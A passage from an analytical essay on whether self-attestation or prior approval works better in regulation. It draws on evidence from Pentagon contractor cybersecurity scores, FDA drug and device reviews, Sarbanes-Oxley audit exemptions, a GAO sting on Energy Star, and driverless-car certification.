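The contractor calculates its own score and files it in a government database, along with the date by which it expects to reach 110. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) calls for only the total, not the result for each requirement. An official who sees an 80 can't tell whether the contractor lacks multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) or something less important. This makes the score hard to compare with anything else the official knows about the contractor.

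However, a contractor can admit to falling short by reporting a low score, which is not a false attestation if it is accurate. A supplement maker can't do this on its form.

The department calls a self-assessment "basic" and assigns it "low" confidence, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. Confidence rises to "medium" if government assessors review the company's security plan with its staff. The most thorough review includes a visit to the company's premises.

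### What government reviewers found

Auditors had found serious problems before the scores existed. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Only nine held controlled unclassified information on their own systems under a current contract, and the auditors found deficiencies at these nine, including weak passwords and unfixed known vulnerabilities. The sample was small and not random. The audit was more conclusive about the department itself, whose contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract and didn't always know which contractors held the information.

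The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, the department's own team of reviewers, produced a larger set of results. Its director said that three-quarters of the 220 contractors it had assessed over three years had failed to implement the baseline controls, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. Some of those roughly 165 companies may have honestly reported low scores, so the figure measures poor security rather than false statements.

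To find out whether the scores are true, reviewers have to score the same company again. Nick DelRosso, an official at the center, presented 16 such comparisons in September 2022, which a compliance vendor wrote up in Etactics' *CyberAB September Town Hall*:

| | Average score | Unmet requirements, if each is worth the average number of points |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own assessment | 56 | About 19 of 110 |
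| Government review | −58 | About 59 of 110 |

The reviewers found about three times as many failings as the companies had admitted. One extreme case can't account for the difference, because even if one of the 16 companies had dropped from the best possible score to the worst, the other 15 would still have dropped by about 100 points on average.

These were medium-level reviews, based on each company's written plan, and the reviewers gave no credit to a plan that merely restated a requirement or affirmed that the company met it. A company with good security but a badly written plan would have lost points, so some of the 114-point gap may be due to poor documentation, though the plan is also the company's main evidence for its score. Etactics doesn't report how the center chose the 16 companies, so the gap can't be generalized to all contractors.

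Many companies lowered their own scores when they expected a review. In March 2022 the department announced that it would start medium-level reviews, partly to learn about smaller contractors. The center noticed scores falling after that, compared entries from before and after the announcement, and found more than 150 that had dropped by over 100 points. One contractor went from a perfect score to the worst possible one.

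The Danish taxpayers who received audit letters also reported more honestly when they expected a check, but officials had chosen them at random, whereas the contractors all heard the same news. Some contractors also raised their scores significantly during the same period, and the center didn't say how many companies could have revised their scores. Still, it is hard to think of another reason for so many companies to lower their own scores so much at that time.

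### Lying, carelessness and misreading

A company may report a false score because it misunderstood a requirement, because nobody checked properly, or because someone lied. The center suggested misunderstanding as one possible explanation for the lowered scores. Some requirements are easy to get wrong. For example, many contractors believed they needed multifactor authentication only for connections to outside systems, when it applies to any access over a network.

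Encryption causes even more trouble. A contractor must use encryption that the government has validated, and installing a security update can make the validation lapse. A company could therefore fall out of compliance by doing something sensible. (The center prefers this to leaving software unpatched, and doesn't deduct points if the company was recently compliant.)

Companies most often failed the requirements for encryption and multifactor authentication, but these two made up only 12 percent of the failures in DelRosso's figures. Even if every one of those failures were an honest misreading, that would not explain the other 88 percent. Companies surely misread some of the other requirements too, so the share due to misreading could be higher than 12 percent.

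Contractors were still struggling most with the same two requirements in 2026, according to an interview with DelRosso in Federal News Network's *Risk Compliance Exchange 2026* (2026). By then the difficulty with encryption was partly practical, because a company whose products don't support validated encryption has to replace them, which takes time. Such a company may understand the rule, but it has a motive to report a better score than it deserves.

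The size of the revisions in 2022 is also evidence against misreading as the main cause. A drop of 100 points equals about 35 requirements of average weight, far more than a company would lose by misunderstanding one technical term. Contractors learned from the announcement that someone might check their scores, but it contained no new information about what the requirements meant. A company that had honestly misread them would have had no reason to change its score unless the news prompted it to read them again.

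That leaves carelessness and lying, which can't be told apart from the center's figures, because an executive would have reason to correct a score before a reviewer arrived whether they had guessed it or invented it. I think most cases were probably carelessness, since a company trying to deceive the government would have been safer claiming a plausible 95 than a perfect score it couldn't defend.

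The 16 companies that the center re-scored also fit this reading. They had claimed an average score of only 56, and a company trying to deceive would hardly have admitted to 19 failures.

### Insiders and the False Claims Act

A false score can be expensive under the False Claims Act, a federal law against cheating the government out of money. If payment depends on meeting the security requirements and the contractor knows it doesn't meet them, each request for payment can be a false claim. The Act doesn't cover honest mistakes, but it does cover reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by not checking whether it complies.

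The law lets an employee who knows of a fraud file a sealed lawsuit on the government's behalf. The government investigates and may take over the case. If it recovers money, the employee gets between 15 and 30 percent, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents such employees.

One of its clients was Kevin Berich, head of security at MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force. Berich sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, his complaint alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply, and that the company had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars by misrepresenting its security.

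MORSECORP filed a self-assessed score. An outside assessment later produced a lower one, and the company allegedly failed to correct its entry promptly. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first False Claims Act settlement based on such a failure. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to resolve allegations about payments it had claimed between January 2018 and February 2023. Berich received $851,000 of this, or 18.5 percent, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.

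Misreading may explain a company's original score, but it can't easily explain why the company would leave that score in place after learning of a lower one. Insiders are best placed to expose this kind of falsehood, because a head of security sees the outside assessor's report, while a government official sees only the total in the database. Insiders are much less useful when nobody at the company has done the assessment, because they have no hidden result to report.

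The threat is still modest for a company whose staff keep quiet. Suppose a contractor would make $3 million in profit from contracts it could win only with a false score. A $4.6 million settlement would deter it only if the chance of getting caught were above 65 percent. By April 2025 the Justice Department had reached nine cybersecurity settlements under an initiative it began in 2021, and only three focused on knowing failure to meet these security controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). About 80,000 contractors hold controlled unclassified information. More cases may be under seal, but the chance of a settlement is far below 65 percent.

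Robert Metzger, a lawyer who has advised the department on supply-chain security, told README that the Act is a poor tool for this job because it gives whistleblowers a financial motive. The law is meant to create that motive, but Metzger's worry has some basis. A company that commissions an outside assessment may create evidence later used to prove it knew the truth, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning one. The rule against reckless disregard reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it.

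The Act is also limited to protecting government money, so it does not cover statements that a company makes only to private customers.

### Towards outside assessors, and back

The department announced in 2019 that it would move away from what Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) calls a "self-attestation" model. Under CMMC, a company has to reach a specified level before it can win a contract, and the level depends on how sensitive its information is. After industry complained about an earlier version, the department settled on three levels:

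| Level | Information held | Requirements | Check under the full plan | Check required by CMMC in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
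| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessment every three years | None specific to this level |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. This partly addresses the problem that security can deteriorate after an assessment, but it relies on another attestation.

The outside assessors are private firms, in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat before the reform. The body that authorises them also had a conflict of interest early in the program, because some of the companies funding it were going to apply to it for accreditation, according to README. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) made ten recommendations about the authorisation process and warned that the department could not be sure its assessors were qualified if the process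 didn't work properly.

There may also have been too few assessors. In 2021 officials estimated that about 40,000 companies would need an outside assessment. By December 2025 the program had 92 authorised firms, so each would have had to complete about 145 assessments a year. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. Officials could issue waivers, but GAO warned that relying on them might defeat the purpose of the program.

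The first phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification began in November 2025 and required only self-assessments. The second would have brought in outside assessors on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses, as quoted in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

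A task force then asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), which is unsurprising because the contractors would have had to pay for the assessments. Davies also argued, more convincingly, that the program relied too heavily on assessments of a company's security at a single point in time. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The security requirements themselves remain in force.

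Contractors' self-reported scores have been rising, but the contractors admit the scores may not be accurate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. In a study covered by MeriTalk, 63 percent of contractors that had completed an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Other contractors would probably do worse, because these companies sought an assessment before it was required and nearly all paid for help to prepare.

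During the suspension, the department will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". What it learns from the latter will depend on how it chooses the companies. Unlike the FCC with its declared devices, the department already has a list of companies and their scores, so it could choose at random. Re-scoring 200 randomly chosen companies would let it estimate the share of false scores to within about seven percentage points. Its reviewers assessed 220 contractors in the three years to 2022, so a sample of 200 should be feasible.

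## Comparisons of the same product with and without a prior check

Re-scoring contractors would show how many of their statements are false, but not whether an outside assessment before the contract would have made their networks safer. To find that out, we need to compare the same kind of product under two different rules. Governments have made a few such comparisons possible, mostly by accident, when they changed a rule or chose a different one from their neighbours. Most of these cases compare a heavy check with a lighter one, or a light check with none, and hardly any compare attestation alone with full approval.

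### Medicines that nobody had checked for effectiveness

The 1962 amendments to American drug law added proof of effectiveness to the existing requirement of safety. They also made the FDA review the medicines it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on safety alone. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes how the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment of more than 3,400 products, then re-evaluated the Academy's reports and published its own findings. A company whose product failed could ask for a hearing before the FDA withdrew its approval.

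By 1984 FDA had classed 2,225 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with 167 pending, according to its *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. It therefore classed 32 percent of the products it had decided on as not effective. The review covered nearly the whole group, so an auditor's choice of cases can't have distorted the figure.

The share of unsupported claims was probably higher than the share of products that failed. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces a letter in which the FDA explained to congressional staff that a product was rated effective if it was effective for at least one use. The products had more than 16,000 claimed uses, or nearly five each. The FDA also estimated that for every product it had approved, five identical or similar ones were on sale. If that ratio also held for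 the products that failed, more than 6,000 products lacked good evidence.

However, a product failed if it lacked substantial evidence that it worked, even without proof that it didn't. A company might well have dropped an old medicine with small sales rather than pay for new trials. Nobody can say how many of the 1,051 failures this explains.

Checking medicines after they were already on sale was also very slow. The FDA lets a medicine stay on sale until its case closes, so delay benefits its maker but hurts a company waiting for a first approval. The agency issued its most recent final decision, on tablets combining two kinds of hormone, on 27 May 2026, more than 63 years after the law passed. Five cases remain open. Karst reports that in 2016 the national drug directory still listed almost 250 versions of medicines with open cases, and only about 50 of them were FDA-approved.

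The re-examination can't show whether the new rule kept useless medicines out after 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the rule hadn't. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the amendments halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the share that didn't work.

How much patients lost depends on which drugs disappeared. Suppose companies launched 100 drugs in some period before the law and 50 in a similar period afterwards, and a third of the first 100 were useless. If all 50 later drugs worked, patients lost 17 of 67 useful drugs, or a quarter. If a third of the 50 were useless too, as Peltzman's result would imply, patients lost half of the useful drugs. The second case is hard to believe, because it would mean that the FDA's checks on whether drugs worked did not reduce the share that were useless.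 Peltzman and the FDA probably had different standards for calling a drug ineffective.

Timing also complicates Peltzman's before-and-after comparison. Shortly before the law passed, thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had become a worldwide scandal, which may have made companies more cautious even without the law.

Thalidomide is a case of one product with and without a prior check. It was already well established around the world when the William Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to let the application take effect because the safety data were insufficient, and the effects on newborns became known by late 1961. However, the law left "investigational use" mostly unregulated, and Merrell had distributed more than two million tablets for that purpose.

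### Devices that reached Europe first

Both Europe and the United States require a check before a high-risk medical device is sold. In Europe the manufacturer hires a private notified body, while in the United States it generally has to give the FDA clinical evidence. Comparing the two systems is therefore better evidence on who should do the check, and how strictly, than on whether to require one.

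*Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) covers ten heart and blood-vessel treatments that used 27 devices newly certified in Europe. Europe authorised devices three to seven years before the United States did, and only seven of the 27 also had FDA approval. The sample is small and comes from one branch of medicine, and companies may have had commercial reasons for not applying in the United States, so the FDA's process may not explain the whole lag.

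*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that devices approved in the EU before the United States have a higher risk of later safety alerts and recalls. The obvious explanation is that the FDA's stricter check catches faults that the EU's notified bodies miss.

The order in which devices enter the two markets could also explain the difference. When a device goes on sale in Europe first, its first large group of patients is there. If doctors discover a fault, the maker can correct it before applying in America. Devices would then draw more alerts in whichever market they entered first, even if the two checks were equally good. Companies may also take their riskier devices to the market where approval is easier. A fair comparison would have to match devices by novelty and by how long they had been in use.

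The data for such a comparison are poor. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 systematic review, found only one study of device recalls in the EU. In that study, Heneghan and colleagues counted the safety notices that manufacturers issued in the United Kingdom, which rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. Devices can hardly have become 12 times as dangerous in four years, so most of the increase must reflect more reporting. The researchers also asked manufacturers for information about 192 withdrawn or recalled devices, including the clinical data behind their approval, but only four manufacturers supplied it. The systematic review also found a direct comparison of European and American recalls, but a consulting firm wrote it with funding from a device industry association.

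Notified bodies have also been reluctant to share data. One refused a request because it worked on the manufacturer's behalf and considered the clinical data commercially sensitive. Wild and colleagues had to use Austrian assessments of whether insurers should pay for a treatment as a proxy for the evidence that notified bodies had seen.

### When the FDA relaxed its own rules

The best evidence against prior checks comes from inside the United States, where the FDA has moved many types of device to less demanding classes. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, followed what happened next. The American system has three classes:

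| Class | What a company usually does before sale | Average cost in an industry survey |
|---|---|---|
| III (high risk) | Gets approval, supported by clinical evidence | $75 million |
| II (moderate risk) | Shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million |
| I (low risk) | Registers its factory | – |

Rogers studied two kinds of FDA reclassification. The first moved 12 device types, including everyday soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, which replaced a heavy check with a lighter one. The second, mostly in 1996 and 1998, moved types such as ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I, which removed the prior check. The second is the closest to a switch from approval to attestation, although Class I doesn't necessarily require a signed statement of safety.

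The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. If patents for a reclassified device rise from 8 to 22 a year, while patents for similar devices that stayed in their class rise from 8 to 10, the estimated effect is 12 extra patents a year. The method works if patents in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reclassification. Rogers tried three sets of comparison devices and found that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

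With the preferred comparison group, the estimates per device type look like this:

| Outcome | Class III to II: level before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: level before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents a year | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (could be chance) |
| New firms patenting, a year | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Price of procedures using the device | $1,653 | +6% (could be chance) | $147 | −27% |
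| Reported hospitalisations a year | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths a year | 0.08 | +0.89 (borderline) | 0.21 | −0.43 (borderline) |

The effects on innovation are large, particularly when the FDA relaxed its strictest check. Companies submitted about four times as many devices as before, and later inventors cited the new patents more often. The least experienced firms increased their submissions by roughly 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced, which suggests that the old rule had protected companies that knew how to deal with the FDA. The old rule also kept some devices from being developed, a loss that an audit of approved products would not reveal.

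Prices fell only after the second kind of change. Rogers reports a 32 percent drop, but that estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 27 percent. When Rogers used human coders instead of an AI model to match devices to medical procedures, the drop was about 13 percent. *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), an earlier account of the research in ProMarket, reported that prices fell roughly 35 percent for devices moved from Class III to II. The 2025 version finds no such fall, so the price results have been less stable than those on innovation.

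Safety is the most important outcome here, and the paper's abstract is too simple on this point. For the 12 device types that moved from Class III to II, the preferred estimate is a statistically significant increase of almost three reported hospitalisations a year for each type. The estimates from the other two comparison groups are nearly the same size but less precise. Rogers calls the rise "economically meaningful" but treats the overall result as no consistent change, and says in the abstract that severe adverse events "do not increase".

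More use could explain the increase, but use would have had to grow almost thirteenfold to explain all of it, or somewhat less if reporting also improved. Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to records of medical procedures, too few to adjust for use. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether replacing the heavy check with the lighter one hurt patients.

For the move from Class II to Class I, by contrast, the estimates show fewer hospitalisations and deaths after the FDA dropped its check. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. In the 1990s a company could often defend itself in court by pointing to the FDA's clearance of its Class II device, and it lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large firms than at small ones, which fits Shavell's point that liability has little effect on a company too poor to pay for the harm it causes.

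In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Brookings Institution economist Matthew Fiedler pointed out that the FDA's database of adverse events began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of these devices changed class. The figures support his concern about the safety data. Each reclassified type averaged only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year before the change, and since a count can't fall below zero, a drop among these devices can explain at most 0.14 of the estimated fall of 1.77. The rest, about 1.6, has to come from a rise among the comparison devices.

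The result could still be right, because if reporting rose everywhere, devices that had become safer would show a smaller rise. But it depends on the new reporting having affected both groups equally. Rogers has since found that reports from sources other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change didn't affect, also fell. Recalls of the reclassified devices dropped by about half relative to similar devices, starting around seven years after the change. These checks make it more plausible that safety improved, but the size of the improvement remains doubtful.

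In a later change, in 2015, the FDA dropped the prior check for more than 200 Class II device types. This gives cleaner evidence because most of these device types no longer had the legal defence, and manufacturers had been reporting to the database for almost 20 years. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, life-threatening events or deaths, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years. New firms entered the market faster. For these devices, the prior check seems to have cost money and kept competitors out without preventing any harm detectable in the data.

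That is strong evidence against prior checks for products of this kind. It applies less well to other products because the FDA chose which devices to release from the check. In 1998, for example, it looked for types with no recent reported deaths, well-understood characteristics, and changes that users could easily detect or that were unlikely to add risk. The check was also weak. Companies had to show only that a device resembled an older one, which the Institute of Medicine had judged insufficient to assure safety. Fiedler doubts that the results for devices that left Class III apply to those that stayed, and Rogers calls premarket review "a compelling approach" for high-risk, groundbreaking products.

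Rogers also estimates how old a type of device should be before it gets lighter rules. Safety tended to improve after reclassification for types that had been on the market longer than about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class II to I). These ages come from a straight line fitted to a limited number of device types, so they are too uncertain to write into law. The reasoning behind them, that regulators learn less from a prior test once years of use have shown how a product fails, is more persuasive.

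### Company accounts that escape an audit

Public companies in the United States must report on their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an outside auditor to check the report. The law calls this "auditor attestation", but it is third-party certification rather than self-attestation. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) notes that in 2010 Congress permanently removed this requirement for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Those companies still report on their own controls.

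Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what the exemption saved and cost between 2007 and 2014:

| Effect of the exemption | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Operating performance lost because companies left weak controls unrepaired | $719 million |
| Fall in market value delayed because companies didn't disclose weak controls | $935 million |

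The savings estimate comes from comparing how much audit fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies, according to freewritings.law (2018). Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a net loss of $331 million. The $935 million doesn't belong in that sum because the shares would have lost that value anyway. The delay moved the loss from people who sold shares during it to people who bought them.

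All the exempt companies saved fees, while the losses came from the ones that misreported. The owner of a well-run small company could therefore reasonably favour the exemption even if investors as a whole lost from it. GAO found in 2025 that compliance costs are proportionally higher for smaller companies, so they also have more to gain from the exemption. GAO added that auditors don't bill separately for this work, which makes any estimate of the savings rough.

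The losses are even harder to estimate because researchers have to infer whether a company's statement was false if no auditor examined its controls. Poor management could also cause both weak controls and poor performance, in which case an audit would not have prevented all $719 million in losses.

A later exemption, for companies with low revenue, allowed a closer comparison. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared companies below the revenue limit with companies just above it. They found no evidence that exempt companies had more misstatements or more suspicious accounting adjustments. The exempt companies did not have more serious control weaknesses either, but that measure is less convincing because companies may find fewer weaknesses when no auditor audits their controls.

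McCallen and colleagues have the better design, since companies on either side of a limit are likely to be similar. But the two studies can both be right, because the low-revenue companies had been audited until the rule changed, and good procedures don't disappear as soon as the audits stop. Most of the companies dropped the audit as soon as they could, and McCallen and colleagues infer that it wasn't worth its price to them. That doesn't establish its value to investors, because the company pays the whole cost of an audit while outsiders get much of the benefit.

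### Invented products with a government label

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for products that use less energy than their competitors. In 2009 and 2010, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up four fake companies, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone, and sought the label for 20 products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the program approved 15 of them, rejected two and hadn't answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

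Most categories required nothing beyond the manufacturer's own figures. Four of the 20 products needed some outside verification, which gives a small comparison within the test:

| Requirement | Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's word | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both rejected products were among the four subject to the requirement. If chance alone had decided which two products failed, both would be among those four about 3 percent of the time. The investigators hadn't assigned the requirement at random, but it is easy to see why it worked. They claimed that a designated laboratory had tested their ventilating fan, and an official who checked with the laboratory found that it had never heard of the fan.

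The one product that got past the third-party verification requirement was a room air cleaner, pictured on the company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Its application was supposed to include a file number from an independent laboratory, but the investigators left the space blank. When officials asked whether the product met the standard, the investigators emailed "yes," and the officials approved it on that attestation.

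The other approvals were even easier. A computer monitor got the label within 30 minutes. Officials questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than any on their list, but accepted another email from the company as an answer. The program also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had processed its energy figures, which were plausible, and probably nobody read the product description.

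Officials told GAO that the legal warning on their forms discouraged false claims. The warning cited the wrong title of the US Code and was missing from some of the forms.

A test with invented products can show that the program would accept false claims, but not how often real companies made them. GAO left out the controls that came after certification, such as tests of products bought in shops and complaints by competitors. Those controls caught some real cases. Complaints from rivals led to an agreement with LG over how it tested refrigerators, and the government later ordered the company to remove the label from some models. But officials admitted that they tested only high-volume products after sale, and by the time a test showed that a product did not meet the standard, buyers who relied on the label had already paid for the electricity it used.

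The agencies then moved away from manufacturers' self-reported figures. Even before GAO published its findings, the EPA had planned to have approved laboratories test products in most categories before certifying them. Graham reported in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that the agencies were making the program less vulnerable to fraud. The change would almost certainly have prevented the certification of a nonexistent alarm clock, because laboratories need a physical product to test. It is less clear whether the change also made real products more efficient. GAO doesn't appear to have repeated its covert test, and even a repeat would not measure whether labelled refrigerators use less electricity than before.

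### What waiting costs

The expected-loss comparison in the theory section assumed a figure for review and delay. Real figures are hard to obtain because researchers have to estimate what would have happened to people if a product had arrived earlier. According to Reason, Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments cost $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that drugs kept off the market could have prevented. That estimate assumes that the law caused the fall in new drugs and that the missing drugs would have been as good as the others. If much of the fall had other causes, or if many of the missing drugs were useless, the true cost was lower.

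Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) finds that easier rules for generic drugs after 2017 preceded more competition and lower prices, and that consumers' gains outweighed some loss of innovation. It also concludes that the faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. In a pandemic, a month's delay can lead to many deaths. But regulators still saw results from large trials before Americans could get the vaccines, so the case supports a quicker check rather than no check.

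Delay also affects which companies develop new kinds of device. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data and found that the first device of a new kind spent about 34 percent longer in the approval process than the first follow-on device. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* puts the cost of this delay at 7 percent of the revenue the pioneer could expect over the product's lifetime. A small company may sensibly decide to let someone else go first. Part of the extra time may be worthwhile, because reviewers have more to learn about a new kind of device, but competitors then benefit from that knowledge without waiting as long.

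A regulator can also shorten the wait by demanding less evidence. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much evidence would be best for different diseases. Under the conventional threshold for drug trials, a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. A looser threshold lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer useful ones. Isakov and colleagues weighted these two errors using data on how much harm each disease does in the United States, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

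An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 27.9 percent, more than ten times the usual 2.5 percent. Patients who will probably die of their disease and have no treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails, but a great deal by missing one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than the usual one. The FDA could therefore be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

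A simplified example shows how the costs determine the threshold. Suppose useful and useless drugs are equally common, and a trial is large enough to detect a useful drug 80 percent of the time at the usual threshold:

| Threshold | Useless drugs that pass | Useful drugs that fail | When this threshold is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 20% | A wrong approval costs about five times as much as a wrong refusal |
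| 27.9% | 27.9% | 1.3% | A wrong refusal costs about ten times as much as a wrong approval |

The regulator could instead keep the 80 percent detection rate and use the looser threshold to run a trial with about a quarter as many patients, which would usually finish sooner.

However, companies would probably respond to a looser threshold. At 27.9 percent, a company with a useless drug that ran two trials would have a 48 percent chance of passing at least one, compared with 5 percent at the usual threshold. More companies would then find it worth trying, and useful drugs would make up a smaller share of applications. A regulator could limit this by requiring companies to register every trial in advance and by counting the failures.

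The FDA has become more open to related methods. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency published guidance on Bayesian statistics, which combine new trial data with earlier evidence, for medical devices in 2010 and has now done so for drugs. These methods can get more information from a small trial, but they don't commit the agency to setting a different threshold for each disease.

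### The comparisons ranked by design

The table starts with the study designs that best isolate the effect of a check. The re-examination of old medicines comes last because it had no comparison group, although its count of failures is the most complete figure here.

| Comparison | Design | Finding | Main rival explanation or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 low-risk device types lose their prior check in 2015 (Rogers) | Difference-in-differences, with little change in liability | No measurable change in safety; more new firms | The FDA chose devices it considered safe, and the old check was weak |
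| Low-revenue companies lose their control audit (McCallen and colleagues) | Companies below a revenue limit against those just above | No measurable fall in reporting quality | Good procedures may outlast the audit |
| Device types move from Class II to I in 1996 and 1998 (Rogers) | Difference-in-differences | Lower prices; fewer serious events | Reporting widened in 1996; liability rose at the same time |
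| 12 device types move from Class III to II (Rogers) | Difference-in-differences with few cases | Far more innovation; more reported hospitalisations | Greater use may explain the hospitalisations |
| Small companies exempt from the control audit (Ge and colleagues) | Exempt against non-exempt companies | $388 million saved, $719 million lost | Poor management may explain some of the losses |
| Invented products submitted to Energy Star (GAO) | Covert test of 20 products | 14 of 16 approved on the maker's word, 1 of 4 where the rules required outside verification | Tiny numbers; no measure of how often real companies lie |
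| Devices approved first in Europe or first in America (*Scoping review*) | Association between markets | More alerts and recalls for devices that reached Europe first | The first market finds the faults; riskier devices may go to Europe |
| New drugs before and after 1962 (Peltzman, in Reason's summary) | One country, before and after | Half as many new drugs, no smaller share of useless ones | Caution after thalidomide; disputed meaning of "ineffective" |
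| Medicines approved from 1938 to 1962 without proof that they worked (FDA) | Near-complete review, no comparison group | 32% of decided products not effective | Some makers may not have thought new trials worth the money |

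## Self-driving cars in notification states and permit states

American states apply different rules to driverless taxis. Waymo carries passengers in Texas and Arizona, where an operator vouches for its cars in writing, and in California, where the state has to approve them first. Companies choose where to operate, as Tesla did when it launched a taxi without a steering wheel in Texas, so the comparison between states is less controlled than the one between reclassified medical devices. But all three states have the same federal crash-reporting rules and the same federal system in which carmakers certify their own vehicles.

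### Carmakers certify their own cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for cars, and carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet those standards before selling them. NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply. Emissions rules, by contrast, require government approval before sale, though Volkswagen cheated despite this requirement. The safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well software drives, so a company could truthfully certify a driverless car that runs red lights.

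Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in it in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified the vehicles as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency opened an audit of that certification the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that NHTSA made the audit public a day later.

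Tesla's certification covers only "applicable" standards. The federal brake standard states that "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", which a car without a pedal can hardly satisfy. Tesla may have concluded that such rules don't apply to a car that no human drives, and NHTSA is examining how far the certification relied on such conclusions. Whether Tesla's statement is true depends on how NHTSA, or eventually a court, interprets the standard. Measuring the car won't settle that question, whereas measuring an LED lamp would settle whether it causes radio interference.

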